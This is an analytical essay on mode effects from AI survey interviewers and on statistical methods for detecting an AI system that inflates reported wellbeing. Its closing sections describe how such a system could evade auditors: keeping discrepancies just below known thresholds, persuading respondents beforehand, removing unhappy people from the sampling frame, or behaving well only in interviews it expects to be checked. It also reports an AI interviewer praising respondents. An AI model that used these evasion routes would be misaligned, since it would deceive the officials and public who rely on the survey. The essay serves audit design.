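*Mode effects on survey item measurement* (2026), a systematic review of experiments, describes the evidence on the size of mode effects as fragmented. Tomova, Silverwood and Wright have made its findings easier to use by putting experimental estimates online in *mode effects database*, where a survey team can look for questions close to its own.

The table below covers only life satisfaction. A minus sign means that scores were lower in the first mode. If a source gives the difference only in points or only in SDs, the other figure is calculated by assuming an SD of 2 points. For Luxembourg, the SD comes instead from the published spread of answers on the five-point scale.

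| Comparison | Source | Points | SDs | Randomized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web minus in person, England, 2024 | Wright and colleagues | −0.5 | −0.27 | Yes |
| Video minus in person, England, 2024 | Worked out from Wright and colleagues | −0.14 to −0.4 | −0.07 to −0.2 | Yes |
| Telephone minus face to face, UK, 2011–12 | Dolan and Kavetsos | +0.49 | +0.25 | No |
| The same, after adjustment | Dolan and Kavetsos | +0.26 | +0.13 | No |
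| Telephone minus face to face, UK, 2019 | ONS | +0.04 | +0.02 | No |
| Web minus telephone, Luxembourg, 2013–15 | Sarracino and colleagues | −0.15 (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.15 | No |
| Web or paper (2021–24) minus face to face (2008–18), Flanders | Verlet and Callens | −0.3 | −0.15 | No |

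## How an AI interviewer changes what people say

If people treat an AI interviewer like a web form, an honestly conducted AI survey should report lower wellbeing than a survey with human interviewers, as the web surveys in England and Luxembourg did. If they treat it like a human caller, the AI and human interviews should produce roughly the same scores. But an AI interview may also have effects of its own, since a web form doesn't hold a conversation and a human can't ask follow-up questions as quickly. Earlier research on mode effects would then be a poor guide even to whether an AI interviewer raises or lowers scores.

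Older automated telephone surveys were closer to the web form, because they played recorded questions and accepted short answers, often by keypad. *AI Telephone Surveying* cites research suggesting that people answer sensitive questions more candidly when no human asks them, and a comparison in which 24% of respondents broke off an automated interview and 2% broke off a human one. Newer AI interviewers can handle interruptions and ask what someone meant, so people may react to them more as they would to a person.

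### Chat interviews with students

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Copenhagen in which 20 students chatted with an AI interviewer and 21 with a trained but non-expert human. The researchers assigned the students at random and told them which kind of interviewer they had. Both groups used the same chat window and answered the same main questions about times they had needed help with their studies.

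The median interview lasted between 28 and 29 minutes in both groups. The AI asked an average of 31 questions and the humans asked 14, and students wrote about 65% more text for the AI. Much of the difference comes from speed, because a human took about 39 seconds to read an answer and write the next question, while the AI took three seconds. The total also depends on how many follow-ups the researchers allowed, and seven of the AI interviews reached the limit.

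Two coders rated how specific the answers were, from 1 to 5. Answers averaged 3.6 with the AI interviewer and 3.8 with the human interviewers, a gap that chance could easily explain. But with so few students, the experiment can't rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points, so it doesn't show that the answers were equally specific. Nearly all the answers in both groups were on topic.

The AI was a small model that the researchers ran on their own computers, and a larger one might have done better. It malfunctioned on the first day, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. They kept that day's human interviews, but their conclusions were the same when they left those out too.

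Guven and colleagues call this the first direct comparison of data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews. Wuttke and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2024, in a paper also titled *AI Conversational Interviewing*. They randomly assigned students in a seminar to AI or human interviewers for a conversation about politics. Research assistants rated the two groups' answers similarly for clarity, detail and relevance, but the study had only five AI interviews and six human ones.

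The 2024 study also mixed the effect of the interviewer with the effect of speaking or typing. People spoke to the human interviewers but could type to the AI, and those who typed gave answers about a third as long as those who spoke. Answers to the AI averaged 52 words, and answers to the human interviewers averaged 33. In Copenhagen, where everyone typed, individual answers were somewhat shorter with the AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The Copenhagen experiment therefore isolates the interviewer's effect better, though it was not strictly the first comparison.

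Neither study asked people to rate their lives, but the AI interviewer in the 2024 study praised respondents, which could affect such ratings. Interviewers were told not to judge answers, and the AI committed 67% of the violations of this rule, usually through praise. The human interviewers more often suggested possible answers. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports approving remarks in voice interviews with 15 students. If an AI tells Ana that her description of her job is inspiring, she may find it harder to rate her life a 4 a minute later.

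### Job interviews with 70,000 applicants

In a much larger experiment, described in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to speak to a human recruiter, to speak to an AI that identified itself at the start, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

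Job offers went to 9.73% of applicants interviewed by the AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by human recruiters, a relative increase of 12%. The applicants interviewed by the AI were also more likely to start the job and stay for at least a month. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI's interviews were more consistent with one another while still adapting to each applicant. They suggest that this gave recruiters more useful information, because differences between human interviewers added noise.

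These results are weak evidence about wellbeing reports. Job applicants want to make a good impression whoever interviews them, and these applicants knew a human recruiter would review the conversation, according to an earlier version of Jabarian and Henkel (2025). Replacing the interviewer therefore didn't remove the human audience. If people give lower wellbeing scores on the web because nobody is watching, this experiment would not have reproduced that effect.

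The outcomes also differ. A job offer depends on how useful an applicant's answers are to a recruiter, whereas the concern in a wellbeing survey is whether the same person would give a different number to a human interviewer. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants interviewed by the AI, mostly by giving medium scores instead of low ones. But the recruiters had conducted the other interviews themselves, so the scores may partly reflect how they judge their own interviews.

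The experiment is more informative about who agrees to talk. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI, and the AI had technical problems in another 7% of cases. Survey respondents have less reason to stay on the line than people who want a job. In the second wave of the pilot in *AI Telephone Surveying*, 29 of the 70 people who answered the phone hung up during the introduction, in which the AI identified itself.

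When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower language and analytical test scores than those who picked a human. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists convenience and perceived fairness among the likely reasons for choosing the AI.

### Answering after a long conversation

An AI interview can change how people answer a later question, even if that question has standard wording and fixed response options. The best evidence comes from an Ohio State University experiment by Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*. In December 2024, they recruited 2,243 Americans from an online panel and asked for their views on raising tariffs and on letting undocumented immigrants stay legally if they meet certain requirements.

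The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the survey:

- Rate each policy on a seven-point scale, with no follow-up.
- Rate each policy, then explain the rating in reply to one fixed written question.
- Rate each policy, then discuss it with an AI interviewer.
- Discuss each policy with the AI, then rate it.
- Discuss each policy with the AI, with no rating at this stage.

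The AI's instructions allowed up to three follow-up questions on each policy and prohibited leading questions. Later in the survey, after questions about personality and politics, everyone who had rated the policies rated them again.

People who talked to the AI wrote more than twice as much as people who answered the fixed question. They also gave more reasons for their views, about 0.75 more on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. NORC's *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews* describes a similar result from a web survey, in which AI follow-ups made answers more specific and detailed but no more relevant or complete.

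Talking to the AI first also changed ratings of one policy. People who discussed immigration before rating it were more supportive than the other groups by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). Their ratings of tariffs showed no such shift. The immigration effect is about 0.18 SD. An effect of that size on life satisfaction would be 0.36 points, more than enough to turn a true 7.1 into a published 7.4.

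The introduction to the rating question could also be the cause. Only the people who talked first saw one that asked them to summarise their thoughts now that they had "thought it through". The AI was also instructed to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments, which may have led them to think of some. Austin and colleagues found little sign that the AI argued with people. A language model flagged the AI for pushing back in about 5% of interviews, and many of those cases were ordinary requests for examples.

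The researchers compared each person's two ratings to see whether an interview changes an opinion someone has already given. The table shows the difference from people who had no follow-up. Polarization is the average movement away from the middle of the scale, in scale points.

| Follow-up after the first rating | Extra people who changed their rating: immigration | The same: tariffs | Polarization: immigration | Polarization: tariffs |
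|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 13 percentage points | 8 points | 0.064 | 0.045 |
| One fixed written question | 6 points | 3 points* | 0.057* | 0.024* |

*The 95% interval includes zero.

The AI interviews changed more ratings than the written question did, but the evidence that the interviews polarized people is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The polarizing effects were tiny on a measure that runs from −3 to 3, and on immigration the written question had nearly the same effect. Explaining a view may push people slightly towards the extremes, however they are asked to explain it.

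Even so, polarization could raise the average in a wellbeing survey, because most people rate their lives above the midpoint. Suppose 80% of people score above 5, 10% score exactly 5 and 10% score below. If everyone who isn't at 5 moves slightly further from it, eight times as many people move up as down. The immigration effect, rescaled to 0–10 and spread evenly among the people who move, would raise the average by about 0.08 points. Nobody has tested whether wellbeing answers shift this way.

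The experiment had no human interviewers, so it can't show whether a conversation with a person would have shifted opinions just as much. If it would, the shift would largely cancel out in a split-mode comparison where both interviewers hold the same conversation before asking for a rating. But the same interview guide can produce different conversations. In Copenhagen the AI asked more than twice as many questions as the humans, and each extra question could remind people of something good or bad.

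The simplest precaution is to ask about wellbeing near the start, as the OECD advises, and to publish that first answer even if the person later changes it. The later answer may be sincere, and perhaps more considered, but it isn't comparable with answers from people who had no such conversation.

A survey team can also measure the effect directly by asking the question at the start of the interview for a random half of the AI arm and at the end for the other half. With 50,000 people in each half and an SD of 2, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.035 points. It requires no extra human interviews, but it can't detect an influence that is the same in both positions, such as the AI's tone of voice.

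### Private subjects and comfort with AI

If people are more willing to admit unhappiness to a machine, an AI interviewer could get lower and more honest scores. The pilot in *AI Telephone Surveying* included questions on personal finances, crime and violence. In a follow-up survey after the second wave, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing these subjects with the AI as with a human, including six who were more comfortable with the AI.

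This is weak evidence of greater honesty. Only 24 people took part in the follow-up, and all of them had stayed on the line long enough to answer at least one of the AI's questions. A human interviewer conducted the follow-up, so some people may have been reluctant to say they preferred the AI.

Applicants in the recruitment experiment rated AI and human interviews similarly on stress and comfort, although the AI felt less natural. Reports of gender discrimination were less common with the AI (3.3%) than with human interviewers (6.0%). This difference might matter in a wellbeing survey where people expect a human interviewer to judge them, but it doesn't show that applicants disclosed more to the AI.

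Feeling less social pressure can also make people put in less effort. In the Copenhagen chats, five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 students with a human interviewer used it. Guven and colleagues suggest that skipping may feel less rude with a machine, or that the students may have tired of the AI's repeated follow-ups. Students in Zhang and colleagues' study said they felt less pressure with the AI but also elaborated less.

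Less pressure could therefore raise or lower the published wellbeing average. The average would fall if people who now say 7 to be polite felt free to say 5, but it would rise if unhappy people felt free not to answer, because missing answers are left out.

### Turning a conversation into a score

Some researchers have tried replacing the rating question with a score that the AI works out from what people say. *ConvScale* (Qin, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 people and a ten-item questionnaire on self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can handle problems. An AI interviewer turned each item into a conversational question. A scoring program then picked out the relevant statements and used them to rate the person on each item. Everyone also filled in the ordinary questionnaire, half before the interview and half after.

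The average scores from the two methods didn't differ significantly, but a study this small could miss a large difference. The correlation between people's two scores was 0.58, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.82. The AI's scores for the ten items were less consistent with each other than the questionnaire's. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and is usually between 0 and 1, was 0.60 for the AI's scores and 0.85 for the questionnaire. The AI's scores on several items were almost unrelated to its scores on the others.

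Where the two methods disagreed, participants saw both scores and the AI's reasons, then chose a final score. They preferred the AI's score in 38 of 72 cases and their own in 31. The written reasons may have swayed them, since only the AI's scores came with any, and Barari and colleagues had found that people readily confirm a chatbot's interpretation of their answers. Some participants said the AI had corrected their habit of underrating themselves. Others objected that it had drawn a general conclusion from a single example.

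Asking for a number avoids most of these problems, although the AI may still have to interpret a vague reply. In the first wave of the AI telephone pilot, the AI recorded "liberal" as "somewhat liberal" without checking, even though "very liberal" was also an option. The developers changed the AI to ask again in such cases.

### The missing estimate for life satisfaction

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to an AI or a human interviewer and compared their life satisfaction. The experiments with human interviewers measured answer quality or whether people were hired. The Ohio State experiment measured opinions but had no human interviewers, and *AI Telephone Surveying* leaves the effect of AI interviewing on survey estimates to future research. The planned comparison of AI and human phone calls mentioned earlier is about immunisation.

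An experiment as small as the one in Copenhagen couldn't fill this gap. With 20 people in one arm and 21 in the other, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in reported life satisfaction only if the difference was at least 1.75 points. With 20,000 people in each arm, the minimum would be about 0.06 points. A recruitment experiment of that size could estimate the difference by adding one question to its feedback survey, as long as applicants believed that recruiters would never see the answer. The AI or human recruiter would have to ask the question aloud, because a web form at the end would measure only the after-effects of the interview.

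Legal restrictions could make a telephone experiment harder to run. Gallup notes that in some countries, including the United States, it may be illegal for an AI to dial people automatically or ask for their consent. Survey firms may need to interview people who have already consented, or have a human start each call and transfer it to the AI. Having a human start each call could help with a comparison, because the firm could randomly assign people to the AI or a human interviewer after they agree to take part. But people who have just spoken to a human may still feel that someone is listening after the AI takes over.

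An estimate might also apply only to the system that produced it. For the 2026 study *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke and colleagues tried switching their chat interviewer from GPT-4o to GPT-5 shortly before fieldwork. With the same instructions, GPT-5 strayed from the topic and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so the team went back to GPT-4o. Guven and colleagues point out that companies can also update a model without announcing it. Such an update could change the interviewer partway through a survey. Parallel human interviews would help the survey team notice the change if they ran throughout fieldwork, but would miss it if they ran only in the first week.

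## How large a discrepancy counts as evidence of tampering

A discrepancy between the AI arm and the human arm can come from the mode effect, tampering, selection or chance. If D is the discrepancy,

D = M + T + S + e,

where M is the mode effect of an honest AI interviewer, T is tampering, S is selection and e is chance. Random assignment and equal effort to reach everyone limit selection, and the survey team can calculate the likely size of chance. That leaves the mode effect and tampering, and a single comparison measures only their sum.

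Suppose the AI arm averages 0.3 points below the human arm. There may be no tampering, and people may give lower scores when no human is asking, as they did on the web in England and Luxembourg. Or this mode effect may be −0.5 points and the system may have added 0.2. A discrepancy of zero is no easier to interpret, because a mode effect of −0.3 and tampering of +0.3 would cancel out. Interviewing more people would measure the discrepancy more precisely but would not show how much of it came from tampering.

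A worked example helps in comparing rules for judging D. Its numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured how an AI interviewer affects life satisfaction:

- Discrepancies from honest AI interviewers centre on −0.15 SD (−0.3 points), with a spread of 0.10 SD because mode effects and selection vary between surveys.
- Tampering adds 0.30 SD (0.6 points).
- The standard error is 0.05 SD, which takes about 400 independent human interviews if the AI arm is very large.

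An honest system would then typically produce a discrepancy of −0.15 SD, and a tampering system one of +0.15 SD. Combining chance variation with the other variation gives each system's discrepancy a total spread of √(0.10² + 0.05²), or about 0.11 SD.

### Testing for any difference

The usual significance test flags any discrepancy more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means more than about 0.10 SD in either direction. Under the assumptions above, it would flag 69% of both honest and tampering systems, because −0.15 and +0.15 are equally far from zero. The team therefore couldn't use a significant result to judge whether the AI had tampered. With more interviews, the test would flag nearly every system of both kinds.

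Medical researchers have the same problem with large databases. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* checked its method on 22 outcomes for which the true effect should have been zero. Ten showed statistically significant effects, although the typical bias was only about 6%. None remained significant once the researchers allowed for that bias.

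A non-significant result can be just as misleading, because the human arm may be too small to detect a real discrepancy. With 50 human interviews, the test would miss a true discrepancy of 0.3 points about four times in five. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, looked at 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the claim was based on a non-significant result.

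This rule puts the burden of proof on the auditors, who must presume there is no discrepancy until they find evidence of one. The operator of the AI system therefore benefits if the auditors can afford only a few human interviews.

### Requiring evidence of agreement

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the discrepancy is large enough to matter. The AI's results pass only if the data rule this out. Drug researchers developed such tests to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

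The team first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest discrepancy it will accept as harmless. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out discrepancies at or below the lower limit and the other those at or above the upper limit. Both tests must succeed, which at a 5% level for each is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. With a margin of ±0.30 SD and a standard error of 0.05 SD, the interval extends 0.08 SD either side of the estimate, so the estimate must be between −0.22 and +0.22 SD.

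Lakens describes an experiment in which people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. A replication with 184 people found averages of 5.22 with organic food and 5.25 without it, on a seven-point scale. The replicators had set a margin of 0.384 points, and both one-sided tests against that margin succeeded, so they could reject an effect that large. With only a standard significance test, they could have concluded only that they hadn't detected an effect.

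A discrepancy can be significantly different from zero and still pass the equivalence test. In the worked example, an estimate of −0.15 SD is three standard errors from zero but well inside the margin. With only about 70 human interviews, the same estimate would not be significantly different from zero, but it also could not be shown to lie inside the margin. The AI's results would then stand under a significance test but not under an equivalence test.

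Election audits assign the burden of proof in the same way, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe rejecting the hypothesis that the announced result is wrong as affirmative evidence that it is right. In both procedures, too little data therefore counts against the reported result, which gives an honest operator a reason to pay for enough human interviews. Just as election officials can switch to a full hand count at any point, a survey team could abandon the AI's figure and use the human interviews instead. Unlike a hand count, though, the human interviews wouldn't establish people's true answers.

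An equivalence test limits the total discrepancy, whatever caused it, so a margin centred on zero is no better than a significance test at telling honest systems from tampering ones. Lakens notes that the limits don't have to be symmetrical. If the team expects an honest discrepancy of −0.15 SD, it can centre the margin there:

| Rule | Honest systems that pass | Tampering systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
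| No significant difference from zero | 31% | 31% |
| Inside a margin of −0.30 to +0.30 SD | 73% | 73% |
| Inside a margin of −0.45 to +0.15 SD | 95% | 23% |

These percentages follow from the assumed numbers. If the honest discrepancy really centred on zero, moving the margin would make it harder for honest systems to pass.

### What a margin of 0.3 SD allows

On a 0-to-10 scale, a margin of 0.3 SD is about 0.6 points. In the British data that Dolan and Kavetsos analysed, unemployed people rated their lives 0.97 points lower than employed people, after adjustment for other characteristics. The margin is 62% of that gap and is larger than the gap between married and single people (0.55 points) or the one associated with a work-limiting disability (0.43 points).

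Even if unemployment causes the whole 0.97-point gap, a programme would have to move 62% of its participants from unemployment into work to raise average life satisfaction by 0.6 points. An AI interviewer could raise the reported average by the same amount and stay within the margin.

A margin that protects the government's decision can be no wider than ±0.2 points (0.1 SD), the distance from the published 7.4 to the 7.2 threshold. But an honest AI with a mode effect of −0.3 points would fall outside that margin however many interviews were conducted. A margin wide enough to allow for ordinary mode effects would therefore be too wide to protect the decision.

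Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical standard can set the margin at the smallest effect their sample could reliably test. With 100 people in each arm, the margin would be about 0.41 SD, or 0.8 points. That may be sensible for a psychologist with a limited budget, but in an audit, spending less on human interviews would widen the margin and let more tampering go undetected.

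The government can avoid part of the problem by limiting only how far the AI average can exceed the human one, since a low AI average wouldn't wrongly save the programme. It also has to decide whether 7.2 refers to an average from human interviews or from AI interviews. If it refers to human interviews, the government needs to check that the AI's average is less than 0.2 points above the human one. The AI's average of 7.4 has almost no sampling error, so this amounts to checking that the human average is above 7.2, which can be done with the human interviews alone.

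The 100,000 AI interviews would then add very little to the national decision, though they would still be useful for smaller groups. If the programme covers 100 districts, a human arm of 1,550 people has only about 15 in each, while the AI arm has 1,000. But a national equivalence test gives little evidence about any one district, because a system that added two points to every score there would change the national discrepancy by only 0.02 points.

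### Weighing the likelihoods

The team can calculate how much more probable the observed discrepancy would be if the AI had tampered than if it were honest, instead of passing or failing the system. This likelihood ratio works like the running score in an election audit. In the worked example, if discrepancies follow a bell curve, the ratio is e^(24D), with D in standard deviations.

The probability of tampering also depends on how likely it was before the discrepancy was found. The team multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. If one system in 100 tampers, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A discrepancy of +0.10 SD is 11 times as likely with tampering as without it, so the odds become 11 to 99, a probability of 10%.

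| Discrepancy | Likelihood ratio | Probability of tampering, from a 1% prior | From a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 SD (−0.3 points) | 37 to 1 for honesty | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0 | Even | 1% | 10% |
| +0.10 SD (+0.2 points) | 11 to 1 for tampering | 10% | 55% |
| +0.20 SD (+0.4 points) | About 120 to 1 for tampering | 55% | 93% |
| +0.30 SD (+0.6 points) | About 1,300 to 1 for tampering | 93% | 99% |

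The last row depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve, under which an honest system's result would almost never fall four spreads from its centre. Real mode effects may produce discrepancies that large more often.

This approach doesn't set a single burden of proof. People who trust the operator can start with a lower prior probability of tampering than people who don't, so they may disagree about the same data. The threshold for acting also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If relying on a tampered result would do 20 times as much harm as repeating an honest survey, the team should repeat the survey when the probability of tampering is above about 5%. A 10% probability would then justify more human interviews, but it would be far too low to justify accusing anyone.

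The results also depend on the size of the tampering. Raising a true 7.1 to a published 7.4 is a shift of 0.3 points, or 0.15 SD, which is half the amount assumed here. Tampering by that much would typically produce a discrepancy of zero, which favours tampering of that size by only 2.5 to 1 and would raise a prior probability of 1% to just 2.4%. This method would therefore usually miss tampering of this size, even though it is large enough to change the government's decision.

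The assumed centre matters even more. Suppose people report satisfaction 0.13 SD higher to AI interviewers than they do in person, as they did to telephone interviewers in Dolan and Kavetsos's data. A discrepancy of +0.10 SD would then favour honesty by 75 to 1 instead of favouring tampering by 11 to 1.

More interviews would not help much. Four times as many would raise the likelihood ratio at +0.10 SD from 11 to 17, and an unlimited number would raise it to only 20. If the team could halve the spread of honest discrepancies to 0.05 SD, the same result would favour tampering by about 400 to 1, enough to raise a 1% prior probability of tampering to 80%. Research into how honest AI interviewers affect answers would therefore be more useful than a larger human arm.

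### Learning the size of innocent errors

Drug safety researchers have a method for estimating the centre and spread from data. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to American health records from the 2009–10 swine flu vaccination campaign. The study used 93 "negative controls", which are health problems that the vaccine shouldn't cause, such as bruised toes and hepatitis C. Any apparent effect on them had to come from bias or chance.

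One of their methods compared health problems in the 28 days after vaccination with rates from the year before. When they checked the data every month for nine months, 28% of the negative controls produced false alarms, against a target of 5%. Correcting only for the repeated checks reduced this to 18%, correcting only for the bias reduced it to 11%, and correcting for both reduced it to 5.4%. Another method, which compared each person's health at different times, had little bias and needed almost no correction.

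The correction fits a bell curve to the errors in the negative controls and combines its spread with the ordinary sampling error, as the worked example does with 0.10 and 0.05. Allowing for more innocent error also means missing more real effects. Schuemie and colleagues advise against guessing the centre and spread because, in their experience, people severely underestimate bias, especially in studies they designed themselves. The same warning applies to the assumed values of −0.15 and 0.10.

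The negative controls for an AI interviewer could be questions where tampering would serve no purpose, such as satisfaction with local parks. The team would ask them in both arms and measure how much the discrepancies varied. Schuemie and colleagues typically use 50 to 100 negative controls, which is too many for a seven-minute call, but the team could divide them among respondents.

A spread based on questions about parks could be much too small for life satisfaction, which had the largest mode effect of any question in the English experiment. Schuemie and colleagues admit that treating a new case like the negative controls is "a leap of faith", but think it a smaller leap than assuming there is no bias. It would be safer to ask the life satisfaction question itself in surveys whose results don't affect the AI or its operator. Each survey would need its own human arm, so even ten estimates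 would be expensive.

The spread can also show that a comparison isn't worth making. *Objective study validity diagnostics* uses the errors in negative controls to test whether a study design is valid, as well as to correct its results. If honest AI interviewers had a spread of 0.3 SD, comparing them with humans could not reveal tampering of 0.15 SD.

### Adding a web arm or a baseline

A third random group could answer the questions on the web with no interviewer. Suppose the human arm averages 7.4 and the web arm 6.9. If people treat an honest AI interviewer as something between a person and a web form, the AI arm's average should be between 6.9 and 7.4, so an average of 7.7 would be suspicious.

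This wouldn't reveal tampering that keeps the AI average inside the range. An average of 7.2 could be accurate, or it could be an honest 6.9 with 0.3 added. An honest AI's average might also fall outside the range, because a conversation can change answers in ways that neither a web form nor a human interviewer would. The third group must have no interviewer at all, because Wright and colleagues found a mode effect even though their in-person respondents typed their answers.

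A baseline would be more informative. Before the real survey, the team could compare human interviewers with an AI interviewer whose software and wording are fixed and whose calls people have inspected. If the AI interviewer is honest, the discrepancy between its results and the human interviewers' results is an estimate of the mode effect, which the team can then subtract from the discrepancy in the real survey.

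Suppose the baseline discrepancy is −0.15 SD and the discrepancy in the real survey is +0.10 SD, each with a standard error of 0.05 SD. Assume also that the mode effect typically changes by only 0.03 SD between the two surveys. The increase of 0.25 SD is then about 160 times as likely with tampering as without it, which raises the probability of tampering from 1% to 62%. Without the baseline, the probability would rise to only 10%.

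The simplest system to inspect would play recorded questions and accept a number from the keypad. But people might react differently to a system that holds a conversation, and the baseline would then measure the wrong mode effect. Using the same conversational system for both surveys avoids that problem, but subtracting the baseline would also remove any tampering present in it. The team would also need a new baseline whenever the developer updated the model or the survey moved to a different population.

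Chicago's public schools used this kind of comparison to catch teachers who had altered their pupils' test answers. Jacob and Levitt, who describe the work in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002), helped the school system choose about 120 classrooms to retest, and specially trained staff guarded the answer sheets. A lower score on the retest wasn't proof of cheating. According to The Chicago Reporter, the schools' chief accountability officer said pupils rarely did as well on a retest because it didn't count for them.

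Jacob and Levitt also retested randomly chosen classrooms, and others with large gains but no suspicious answers, to find out how far scores would drop without cheating. These classrooms kept almost all their gains, while scores in the suspected classrooms fell sharply. Poor motivation on the retest could not explain that difference unless it mainly affected the suspected classrooms. For AI interviews, surveys in which the system had nothing to gain would be the equivalent of the unsuspected classrooms.

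### Sudden changes and convenient results

A mode effect should stay fairly steady while the interviewer, questions and population stay the same. If the discrepancy jumps just after the government announces the 7.2 threshold, tampering becomes a better explanation. A jump just after a software update is harder to interpret, because the new version may phrase its questions differently.

Weekly comparisons would often be too noisy to show a jump. If humans conduct 1,550 interviews over ten weeks, each week's average has a standard error of about 0.16 points, even before allowing for differences between interviewers. Comparing the first five weeks with the last five reduces the standard error of the change to about 0.10, so a jump of 0.3 points would be noticeable. A system that increased its tampering gradually would be harder to catch.

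Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms whose scores rose unusually fast one year and then rose little or fell the next, because gains from altered answers, unlike gains from learning, don't carry over. They combined this with a check for suspicious answer patterns, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of questions. Big swings in scores were about equally common in most classrooms, but much more common in those with the most suspicious answers.

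A survey team could combine clues in the same way. If a discrepancy favours tampering by 11 to 1, and a separate clue from the recordings favours it by 10 to 1, together they favour it by 110 to 1. Starting from a 1% prior, the probability of tampering rises to 53%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if no innocent cause, such as a faulty software update, would tend to produce both clues.

Tampering is also more likely where the AI or its operator would benefit from it. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) found more apparent cheating in low-scoring Chicago schools that risked being put on probation. Apparent cheating also increased in the affected grades when pupils' promotion to the next year came to depend on their scores. Jacob and Levitt concluded that small changes in incentives had strong effects, and warned especially about rules with a sharp cut-off, like the government's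 7.2 threshold.

If each district had its own threshold, the team could compare discrepancies in districts close to their threshold with those in districts far from it. A mode effect shared by all districts would cancel out. The comparison requires about four times as many human interviews as estimating one overall discrepancy with the same precision. The mode effect may also vary between districts, since those close to their threshold may have poorer or older residents, who may react differently to an AI interviewer.

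*When the Cat is Near, the Mice Won't Play* (Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco, 2012) studied national tests in Italian schools, where officials had sent outside examiners to randomly selected classrooms. An examiner's presence reduced correct answers by 3.6 to 5.4 percentage points compared with schools that had no examiner. The examiner might have prevented cheating, or a stranger might have distracted the children. Similarly, a gap between AI and human interviews might reflect tampering or a mode effect.

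Bertoni and colleagues think reduced cheating is the more likely explanation. Scores also fell by about one percentage point in other classrooms at the same schools, which had no stranger present to distract anyone. The effect was larger in southern Italy than in the north. *Counting rotten apples*, a separate analysis of Italian test scores, found that correcting for manipulation reversed the ranking of the country's regions.

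Proof that someone altered the results may not show why. *In a Small Moment* (Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, 2016) attributes the manipulation of test scores in southern Italy to teachers avoiding work. Similarly, an AI system might fill in plausible scores for unclear answers because that finishes the call sooner. The published average would then be wrong even if nothing in the system's training or instructions favoured higher scores.

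The team could test directly whether incentives affect the AI's results. For each call, it could tell the system at random that the answer will or won't count towards the government's decision, without telling the respondent. The average answers in the two groups should be the same if the system isn't tampering, and any mode effect that doesn't depend on the message would cancel out. This would be as sensitive as the earlier test of question order and would require no extra human interviews. Nobody appears to have tried it with wellbeing interviews. The test would miss a system that tampered with every call, or one that didn't believe the message.

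### Setting thresholds and responses in advance

The team should decide what it will do about each possible result before it sees any data. Otherwise, officials can explain away a large discrepancy as a mode effect or call a small one tampering, depending on whether they like the published average. *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends setting thresholds in advance for the same kind of judgement in medical studies.

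For the worked example, a plan might look like this:

| Discrepancy | Response | Honest systems | Tampering systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.40 SD | Look for faults or downward tampering | 1% | Almost none |
| −0.40 to 0 SD | Publish the AI results and the discrepancy | 90% | 9% |
| 0 to +0.20 SD | Base the decision on the human interviews, add more of them and check the recordings | 9% | 58% |
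| Above +0.20 SD | Stop using the system and investigate | 0.1% | 33% |

The last two columns show how often systems of each kind would land in each row. If only 1% of systems tamper, most of those in the third row are honest, so the response for that row should be one an honest operator can accept. The response in the fourth row is an investigation because a discrepancy alone can't show who or what caused it. Chicago likewise used its retest results to open investigations into 29 classrooms.

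If the team plans to check the discrepancy every week, it needs stricter thresholds than for a single check at the end. Schuemie and colleagues set theirs by simulation. A survey team could simulate thousands of honest surveys using the expected centre and spread, record the highest weekly discrepancy in each, and choose a threshold that only 5% of the simulated surveys exceed.

A system with access to the thresholds could try to keep discrepancies just below them. The team could keep the thresholds secret during the survey and publish a hash of the plan beforehand, so that anyone could later verify that the plan hadn't changed.

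The plan should also specify when to repeat the comparison. *External Monitors and Score Manipulation in Italian Schools* (Bertoni, Brunello and colleagues, 2019) found that a visit from an outside examiner still reduced score manipulation a year later, but the effect had disappeared by the second year.

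## Tampering that leaves both arms in agreement

Discrepancy thresholds are useful only if tampering makes the AI-conducted and human-conducted interviews disagree. An AI system can avoid a discrepancy by also changing what people tell human interviewers, or by tampering only with interviews that auditors don't compare.

Suppose again that participants would average 7.1 without interference and that the AI publishes 7.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that an honest AI interviewer has no mode effect.

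| What the AI system does | Record audit | Human arm |
|---|---|---|
| Persuades people beforehand that they are content | Scores match the recordings | Averages 7.4 |
| Leaves unhappy people off the list that both samples come from | Scores match the recordings | Averages 7.4 |
| Behaves well only in interviews it expects people to check | Scores match in the interviews it expected auditors to choose | Averages 7.1, but so do the AI interviews set aside for comparison |
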